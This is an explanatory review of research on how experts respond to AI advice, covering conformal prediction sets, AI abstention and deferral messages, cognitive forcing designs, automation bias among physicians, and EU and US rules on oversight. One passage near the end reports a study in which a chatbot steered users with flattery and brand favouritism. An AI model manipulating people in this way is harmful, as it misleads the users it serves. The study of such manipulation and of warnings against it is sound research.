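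A prediction set is a list of possible answers, built so that such lists include the right answer at a chosen rate, called coverage. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of AI for classifying cancers, the sets contained the right answer in 79.7% of the cases where the AI's first answer was wrong. For one breast tumour, the set included answers with different levels of HER2, a protein that guides treatment, so a doctor would know to order another test before choosing a treatment.

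A high figure like this follows largely from the chosen coverage, meaning how often the lists are set to contain the right answer. If an AI's first answer is right in 70 of 100 cases and its lists contain the right answer in 90, the lists contain it in 20 of the 30 cases where the first answer was wrong. The doctor still has to pick it from the list.

### How conformal prediction builds a list

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of almost any AI classifier into prediction sets. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version. It requires calibration cases, which are patients with a known diagnosis whom the AI did not see in training. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90% coverage, the steps are:

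1. Score each calibration case as 1 minus the probability the AI gave to the true diagnosis. A score near 1 means that the AI thought the truth very unlikely.
2. Put the 99 scores in order and find the cut-off. Its position is (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way, and list each one that scores at or below the cut-off.

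Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The list then includes every diagnosis to which the AI gives a probability of at least 15%.

| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Blood clot | Asthma | Diagnoses listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 92% | 5% | 2% | 1% | Pneumonia |
| Patient 2 | 45% | 35% | 16% | 4% | Pneumonia, heart failure, blood clot |

The method works because a new patient's true diagnosis also has a score. If the patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when it is sorted together with the 99 calibration scores. At 90 of those ranks it is no higher than the cut-off, so the list contains the true diagnosis 90% of the time.

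This holds even if the AI's probabilities aren't calibrated. A poor AI produces longer lists, but their coverage is still 90%. But the guarantee can fail if new cases differ from those used for calibration, for example because the hospital has bought a new scanner.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Coverage is an average over many patients and may not apply to each one. Suppose a hospital sees 800 patients with common conditions and 200 with rare ones. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 760 of the first group (95%) and 140 of the second (70%), overall coverage is 90%. A doctor who relied on that figure when treating someone with a rare condition would overestimate the chance that the list includes the right diagnosis, which is 70%.

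No method can guarantee coverage for each individual without further assumptions about the data, yet Hullman and colleagues point out that some researchers have described conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Researchers can aim for 90% coverage within chosen groups, such as each age group, but this takes more calibration cases.

Coverage also depends on which calibration cases a hospital happens to collect. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for this variation. The table applies it to a 90% target, and the standard deviation shows how far actual coverage typically differs from the target.

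| Calibration cases | Cut-off | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Largest score | 9.0 points |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 6.5 points |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 3.0 points |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 0.9 points |

In every row, coverage averages 90% over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn. But the hospital has only one sample, and with nine cases its lists could easily have 80% coverage. With eight cases or fewer, the method can meet the target only by listing every possible diagnosis. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee that holds for any sample size may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on samples that are too small.

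Setting a limit on rare but serious errors requires even more data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tests a related method on three kinds of medical image. None of the three had enough severe cases to support a 1% limit on severe errors, even if the system had made no errors. The simplest statistical test requires 299 severe cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

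### Lists that change length

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested lists on 450 online participants. Each did one of three tasks: recognizing objects photographed from odd angles, identifying the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. They worked without AI, with a list that always had three answers, or with a conformal set. Both kinds of list had about the same coverage, which participants knew.

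Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists in all three tasks. The table gives the difference as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average person in the better group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
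|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of conformal set | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Advantage over fixed lists (Cohen's d) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy of the AI's first answer | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| More accurate than the AI's first answer with conformal sets? | Yes | No | No |

Conformal sets helped most when they contained only one answer. A fixed list included two wrong answers with the right one even when the AI was almost certain. When Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the sets in the emotion task slightly, to an average of 2.8 answers, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, still above the 55.4% with fixed lists.

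The experiment shows that a list should be short when the AI is confident, but it does not show that a list is better than a single answer, because no group saw only the AI's first choice. In the emotion and name tasks, participants would have done better by always giving the AI's first choice than they did with either kind of list. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster, either.

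### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared sets with single answers in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 600 online participants to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw no AI advice, the AI's first answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. Twelve of the images had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made them unlike the images the AI had learned from.

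The table shows estimated accuracy on these distorted images. It splits the hard images into two groups by the size of their conformal sets, which averaged 30 labels in one group and 91 in the other.

| | Easy images | Hard images, about 30 labels | Hard images, about 91 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| First answer | 89.6% | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten answers | 85.7% | 36.3% | 30.1% |
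| Conformal set | 79.5% | 45.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy images, the AI's first answer was always right, so the other labels in a set could only distract. On the hard images, the first answer was almost always wrong, while the sets contained the right label 90% of the time. Participants who saw sets did much better than those who saw only the first answer, but on the images with the longest sets they did no better than participants without AI.

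Finding the right label in a long list is hard. On undistorted images, when participants with conformal sets gave a wrong answer, the set contained the right one 60% of the time. The displays differed in confidence scores as well as length, since the AI's first answer and its top ten came with scores and the sets did not. The sets' good coverage on distorted images was not guaranteed, because these images differed from those used for calibration. With another kind of distortion, many more sets might have lacked the right label.

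### Cardiologists with one diagnosis or several

Doctors choose from far fewer than 1,000 labels and know what the alternatives mean, so they may find lists easier to use. Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* with 62 cardiologists reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). A simulated AI gave one group a single diagnosis and the other a set of possible diagnoses.

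The cardiologists with sets were significantly more accurate than those with single answers. The advantage was clearest in complex cases (d = 0.53) and among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience (d = 0.67). With an effect of that size, the average less experienced cardiologist with sets would do better than about 75% of similar colleagues with single answers. Adding a written explanation relevant to the case improved accuracy further (d = 0.62).

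A set may help by including the right diagnosis when a single answer would be wrong, or by prompting a doctor to consider alternatives. Overall accuracy does not separate these effects or measure how often the cardiologists rejected wrong suggestions. The AI was simulated, so a real system's sets might be longer or leave out the right diagnosis more often.

Other evidence from medicine is mixed. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues cite a study by Levy and colleagues in which experts labelled medical concepts in clinical notes. It concluded that suggesting several options may give better overall accuracy than suggesting one. But in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, ranked lists of five diagnoses increased radiologists' over-reliance on GPT-4. The lists were always the same length, so their length did not reflect the model's uncertainty.

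### Why coverage is not the same as usefulness

A doctor who knows that a disease has a calibrated probability of 30% can weigh the harm of missing it against the harm of treating it unnecessarily. A set of possible diagnoses doesn't give the probability of each one. Hullman and colleagues argue that there is therefore no single correct way to use a set, and that its value depends on the person's strategy.

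They illustrate this with three possible answers, A, B and C, which start with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. An AI with 95% coverage lists only B and C. The table shows what a doctor might then believe. The figures in its last row are invented.

| Use of the list | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing it | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Checks an existing opinion against it | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| Treats every listed answer as equally likely | 0% | 50% | 50% |
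| Knows the true answers in past cases with the same list | 10% | 30% | 60% |

A doctor who checks an existing opinion against the list gives the listed answers a combined probability of 95% and divides it according to how common each was beforehand. This is a mistake, because 95% is the average coverage across lists and may not hold for this one. A doctor who treats the listed answers as equally likely ignores what they already knew about B and C. In the invented record, C is twice as likely as B. A doctor who knew this record could make the best possible use of the list, but few doctors would have seen enough identical lists to learn it.

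A cautious doctor might instead choose the action whose worst outcome is least harmful. If B is psoriasis and C is melanoma, the doctor would refer the patient to a specialist, because an unnecessary referral does less harm than an untreated cancer. Hullman and colleagues describe a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that this strategy is best for someone who knows only the list and its coverage and wants to limit the worst case. The strategy would lead to many unnecessary referrals if serious diseases often appeared on the lists.

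Clinicians interviewed by Lu and colleagues described two other uses for sets: ruling out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, and identifying patients who should stay in hospital. Average coverage is a poor guide for ruling out a condition, because the doctor needs to know how often that particular condition is missing from the list when the patient has it.

Coverage also reflects only the information given to the AI. If an AI lists possible diagnoses for a mole based only on a photograph, and the patient then mentions that the mole has recently changed, the doctor should reconsider the possible diagnoses, including those not on the list.

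### Restricting the expert to the list

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues propose a simpler rule: the expert must choose an answer from the list, and so doesn't have to judge when to trust the AI. A longer list contains the right answer more often but leaves a harder choice, so they look for how often the list should contain the right answer for experts to make the fewest errors. The system greatly reduced errors in simulations, but the experts' choices were simulated with a mathematical model.

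In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested the rule in an experiment where 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers about images of everyday things. Some participants had to choose from the list, while others were encouraged to do so but could give another answer. Those who had to choose from it were more accurate.

For example, suppose lists contain the right answer in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a person who may answer outside the list does so 60 times. In 20 of these cases, the right answer is missing from the list, and the person finds it 10 times. In the other 40, the right answer is on the list, so the person's answer is wrong. If the person would have picked correctly from the list in 20 of those 40 cases, requiring them to choose from it prevents 20 errors and causes 10.

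The restriction can still harm people whose cases the expert would have judged correctly alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm. If the lists miss the right answer in 50 cases and the expert would have got 30 of them right without AI, the restriction turns all 30 into errors. The paper used data from two experiments with people and found that the settings with the highest accuracy could also cause more of this harm.

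Designers can estimate the harm before using the system on anyone by counting how often experts working alone are right when the list is wrong. This assumes that shortening a list never makes an expert miss an answer that is still on it. No experiment can confirm this for an individual decision, because nobody can make the same decision twice under identical conditions. Researchers can test a weaker assumption, but it gives only a range for the harm.

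The human tests used everyday images that participants had no special information about. A doctor who has examined the patient may have a good reason to choose a diagnosis that the AI left out, but a rule that limits choices to the AI's list would forbid it.

### When the AI withholds its answer

When a list becomes very long, the AI may do better to give no answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for the hard images on which people shown long lists did no better than people without AI. Withholding an answer when the AI is too uncertain is called abstention. Developers often estimate its benefit by assuming that people then decide exactly as they would have without AI.

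*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The patients had breathing failure, as in the researchers' earlier experiment with a biased AI. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these.

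Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones. The next table covers only the conditions for which the researchers had chosen to withhold the AI's prediction from the second group.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
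|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all of the increase in unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed necessary treatments as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. The 7-point gap in accuracy between withheld predictions and no AI could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment for this illness may be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one.

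When the AI gave no prediction for a disease, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They may also have focused on the diseases it did give predictions for. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians.

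The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so they withheld every wrong one. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would still show some of them.

### What the deferral message contains

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, varied what people read when an AI deferred a case to them. They asked 198 online participants whether 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI had been too uncertain to decide on any of them, and its best guess was right for half. Each photograph came with one of four messages: no information about the AI, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's guess, or both the note and the guess.

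Participants were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only the deferral note, and 58.4% when they saw no information about the AI. Bondi and colleagues think participants may have taken the note as a sign that an image was difficult, and so concentrated harder.

Showing the AI's guess lowered accuracy overall. Compared with no information, seeing only the guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the guess was right and lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Participants already tended to agree with the AI on the images it got right, so a right guess had less room to help. This suggests that an AI that passes a difficult case to a person should not also show its best guess, at least when such guesses are right no more than half the time.

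Two specialists who worked with these wildlife images took the same test, and both were more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred. Two people are too few to show how experts generally respond.

The deferral note helped in this experiment, but the message in the hospital experiment led clinicians to miss treatments. One likely reason is that the wildlife AI deferred on the only question asked about each image, while the hospital AI deferred on some diseases and gave predictions for others. A message such as "heart failure not assessed" might make it clearer that the AI has not ruled the disease out, but neither experiment compared different wordings of the deferral message.

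### How silence affects the advice that remains

Abstention can also change how people respond when the AI does give advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions. They chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. Two options in each decision were equally good, and the AI always recommended one of them.

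One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when it judged that advice would help, and saw "No advice available" on two decisions. The researchers chose these two at random, so withholding advice on them did not make the remaining advice better. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often participants switched to the recommended option.

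| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who rated their own expertise highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The "experts" here were the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest, not finance professionals. The effect of abstention differed significantly between them and the other participants. Among the others, the small drop in acceptance could be due to chance. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention.

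Abstention seems to have kept these self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. When their first choice was wrong, both groups initially accepted the AI's correction at similar rates (57% with constant advice and 61% with abstention). Later, the rate fell to 41% for those who received constant advice, but was 67% for those whose AI had sometimes abstained.

The self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues think that evaluating advice every time tires these experts. But in their analysis, the lower mental demand accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

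If professionals respond in the same way, letting an AI withhold an answer could make experts who have grown tired of its constant suggestions less likely to dismiss good advice. It could also make them more likely to follow the wrong advice that remains. The experiment could not detect this risk because all the advice in it was correct.

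## Do warnings, training and rules correct how experts respond to AI advice?

Remedies for over-reliance can also make people doubt correct advice, and few experiments have measured both effects in experts. Physicians trained to use AI critically have still been misled by its errors. The most promising result with physicians comes from a warning that gave them new information about how reliable each answer was.

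### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person think, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea from medical decision-making to AI advice. They argued that people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general view of how good it is, and rarely study each recommendation and its explanation. On this view, better explanations do little unless something makes people read them.

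Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. The researchers tested three forcing designs:

- **Wait:** the advice appeared after 30 seconds.
- **On demand:** participants had to click a button to see the advice.
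- **Answer first:** participants used a human-first workflow.

Other participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

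Forcing people to stop and think reduced their over-reliance on AI but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so these averages imply that accuracy on the other meals was about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. By this estimate, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, forcing would improve overall accuracy only with an AI that is wrong more than about 21% of the time.

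Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing significantly helped only participants who said they enjoy demanding mental work. Experts may be more motivated than online participants, but busy radiologists may be less willing to wait 30 seconds.

### Physicians with a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested the answer-first design with 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI described as 96% accurate. The AI's actual accuracy was 90% on the first ten sounds, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

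Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten, when every recommendation was wrong. On those last ten, participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. Each sound had only two possible answers, so the answer-first group ended up agreeing with wrong advice 48% of the time. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate during the experiment. Many of them must therefore have abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

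Only six participants (12.5%) reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, though 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants lost confidence in their own answers faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led them to question their own judgement instead of the AI.

An AI that is always wrong is an extreme test, and in the last ten cases the researchers also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, which may have confused people. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on physicians to notice when an AI starts failing badly than against asking for their answer first in ordinary use. Answering first made veterinary radiologists less likely to follow a more stable AI, but they also rejected much of its correct advice.

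### Comparing an X-ray with labelled examples

Experts may think harder about a diagnosis if they have something to check it against. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) developed a display for this purpose in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. When the AI suggests a diagnosis, the software retrieves four X-rays of other patients in whom physicians confirmed that diagnosis. The expert then compares them with the new patient's X-ray and decides whether it shows the same disease.

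The researchers tested the method with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays by choosing from 14 options, and saw three of the X-rays with each display in the table. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
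| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

The examples did not help physicians catch the AI's errors. When the AI was right, physicians' accuracy was 5 points higher with examples than with the diagnosis alone, but each accuracy figure is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction. On the X-rays the AI got wrong, physicians did just as badly without AI. This makes the study a weak test of over-reliance, because few physicians would have answered correctly without the wrong advice.

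All four examples show the disease the AI has suggested, so if the patient has another disease that looks similar, the comparison may seem to confirm the AI's mistake. Examples of the most likely alternative would help the reader tell the two diseases apart.

Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (2025), propose a display that presents two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument, and leaves the clinician to decide between them. In one version, a single system generates both arguments. In the other, two systems each defend one diagnosis. They were still collecting data when they described the experiment, so there is no evidence yet that the display improves decisions.

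### Physicians trained to question AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained physicians resist a language model's errors. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The researchers offered half of them ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

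| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct main diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered reasoning scores on the other three by about 28 points. Physicians could ignore the advice or use other resources. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors may have had a larger effect on those who read them.

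The trial by Qazi and colleagues shows that trained physicians can still follow wrong advice, but it doesn't show whether training helped, because every participant had received it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* can't show this either, because all 60 physicians in its trial were trained. A direct test would train some physicians and not others, then give both groups right and wrong advice. The Qazi trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap between its groups may have arisen because right advice helped, not because wrong advice did harm.

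Feedback on past performance, a more specific kind of training, barely changed how often radiologists in the prostate MRI study agreed with the AI.

### Warnings about individual answers

Physicians can't tell from a general lesson about AI errors which answer to doubt. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) added a warning system to advice from ChatGPT-5.1. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases, again with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three other language models.

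Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). The published summary combines scores from cases with and without errors, so it is unclear whether the physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice or did both. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot separate their effects.

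The traffic light reminded physicians to be careful, but it also gave them new information: a second opinion from other models on each answer. The deliberately planted errors may have been fairly easy for those models to detect. If all the models made the same mistake on a real case, the light could turn green and make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings, with and without a required written response, on 150 laypeople. Participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example with flattery or by favouring a brand. Without warnings, they followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings that appeared as the manipulation happened reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to each warning, there was no detectable improvement over having no warnings. Writing may have distracted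 them from the chatbot's message, although the researchers did not measure attention.

These warnings worked without making participants noticeably more aware of the manipulation. But the researchers measured responses only to manipulative advice, so the warnings might also have made people less likely to follow good advice. A similar problem arose when researchers replaced instructions with flags in emergency calls, which weakened the influence of both right and wrong advice.

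### The best support depends on the task

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kinds of support had different effects on two tasks. In one experiment, 100 participants solved visual puzzles by finding the missing part of a pattern. In another, 80 participants answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right 60% of the time in both experiments.

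| | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

For the logic questions, the AI's written explanations helped people both follow its right advice and correct its wrong advice. People who saw only the AI's answer followed 62.5% of the right advice and corrected 27.5% of the wrong advice, for an overall accuracy of 48.5%. With the AI's explanations, accuracy rose to 72.5%, higher than the AI's own 60% and the 55.5% people reached with explanations written by human experts.

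For the visual puzzles, no form of support was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. The rate of corrected errors was highest with probabilities, but the difference could be due to chance. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, explanations made participants more confident in their answers to such puzzles without making them more accurate.

One possible reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to check an argument, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to check against the image. But the two experiments also differed in other ways. Different models supplied the explanations and the probabilities for the visual puzzles, so their mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot. Each group had only 20 people, and none of the tasks was professional work. The results are a reason to test a display on the task experts will use it for, but they don't show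 that written explanations suit lawyers and probabilities suit radiologists.

### Who will see that the expert disagreed?

A radiologist who overrules an AI may later have to defend that decision, so what happens to the AI's output afterwards is part of how the advice is presented. Bernstein and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They worked without AI the first time, and the other three times they saw supposed AI results, 12 of which were wrong.

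The researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would either stay in the patient's file or be deleted. On one occasion, the AI also drew a box around the suspicious area. The table gives the radiologists' errors on the 12 X-rays where the AI was wrong.

| | Missed a needed scan | Ordered an unnecessary scan |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
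| Results deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists ordered more unnecessary scans when they expected the results to stay on file than when they expected them to be deleted. The AI's advice was the same in both cases, so the difference probably came from how they thought others would later judge them for disagreeing with it. The effect was small compared with the harm from the wrong advice, and six radiologists are too few to estimate it precisely. The box reduced missed scans, perhaps because its absence or position gave radiologists something specific to check.

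Experts' concern about being judged is realistic. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 mock jurors about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about half sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, but nearly three-quarters did when the AI had detected it. Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms brought the share back to about half.

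Deleting the AI's results could weaken the legal pressure to act on doubtful alarms, but it would also destroy evidence that a hospital needs to detect when the AI is failing. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able to detect such failures than individual physicians, because they can monitor many cases. Keeping the results with the AI's error rates would preserve the evidence and give jurors the context they need, though nobody has tested whether this changes what radiologists do.

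### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many AI medical devices and tools that help judges interpret facts or law. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act defines as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output.

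In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these requirements until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in courts, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The experiments support the Act's concern about automation bias, but give little reason to think that awareness alone will prevent it. Physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse when it contained errors. The right to override an AI helps only if people can tell when to override it, and in the heart-sound experiment most participants did not notice even a complete failure.

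Article 14 does not mention the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. A developer could comply with its wording by repeating warnings that make experts distrust a good system.

### The US rules on decision software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device. The software must support a health professional's decision and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the exemption would not cover the AI in most of the radiology experiments. The exemption matters more for software that suggests diagnoses or treatments from a patient's written record.

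Under the 2022 version of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, software could qualify for the legal exemption from device requirements if it gave a list of options, but not if it gave a single specific directive, partly because of automation bias. The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026 and now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

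The evidence is mixed on whether experts should be shown a list of options rather than one. Cardiologists were more accurate with a set of possible diagnoses than with one, but radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses more often when these came first in a ranked list. In a trial reported by RheumNow, physicians considered changing a patient's treatment after seeing either one alternative or up to four in the health record. The findings challenge a 1995 study that suggested extra options make doctors more likely to keep the existing plan. However, the trial did not involve AI advice and the options were appropriate, so it cannot show whether a list helps doctors reject an AI's mistakes.

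The 2026 exception has a different weakness. Software may overlook a reasonable alternative and so give a single recommendation when a doctor most needs to see another option. Whether only one option is appropriate is a medical judgement that the software's confidence cannot settle.

Requiring that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation has better support, as long as they can check it against the patient. But they may not check it even when they can.
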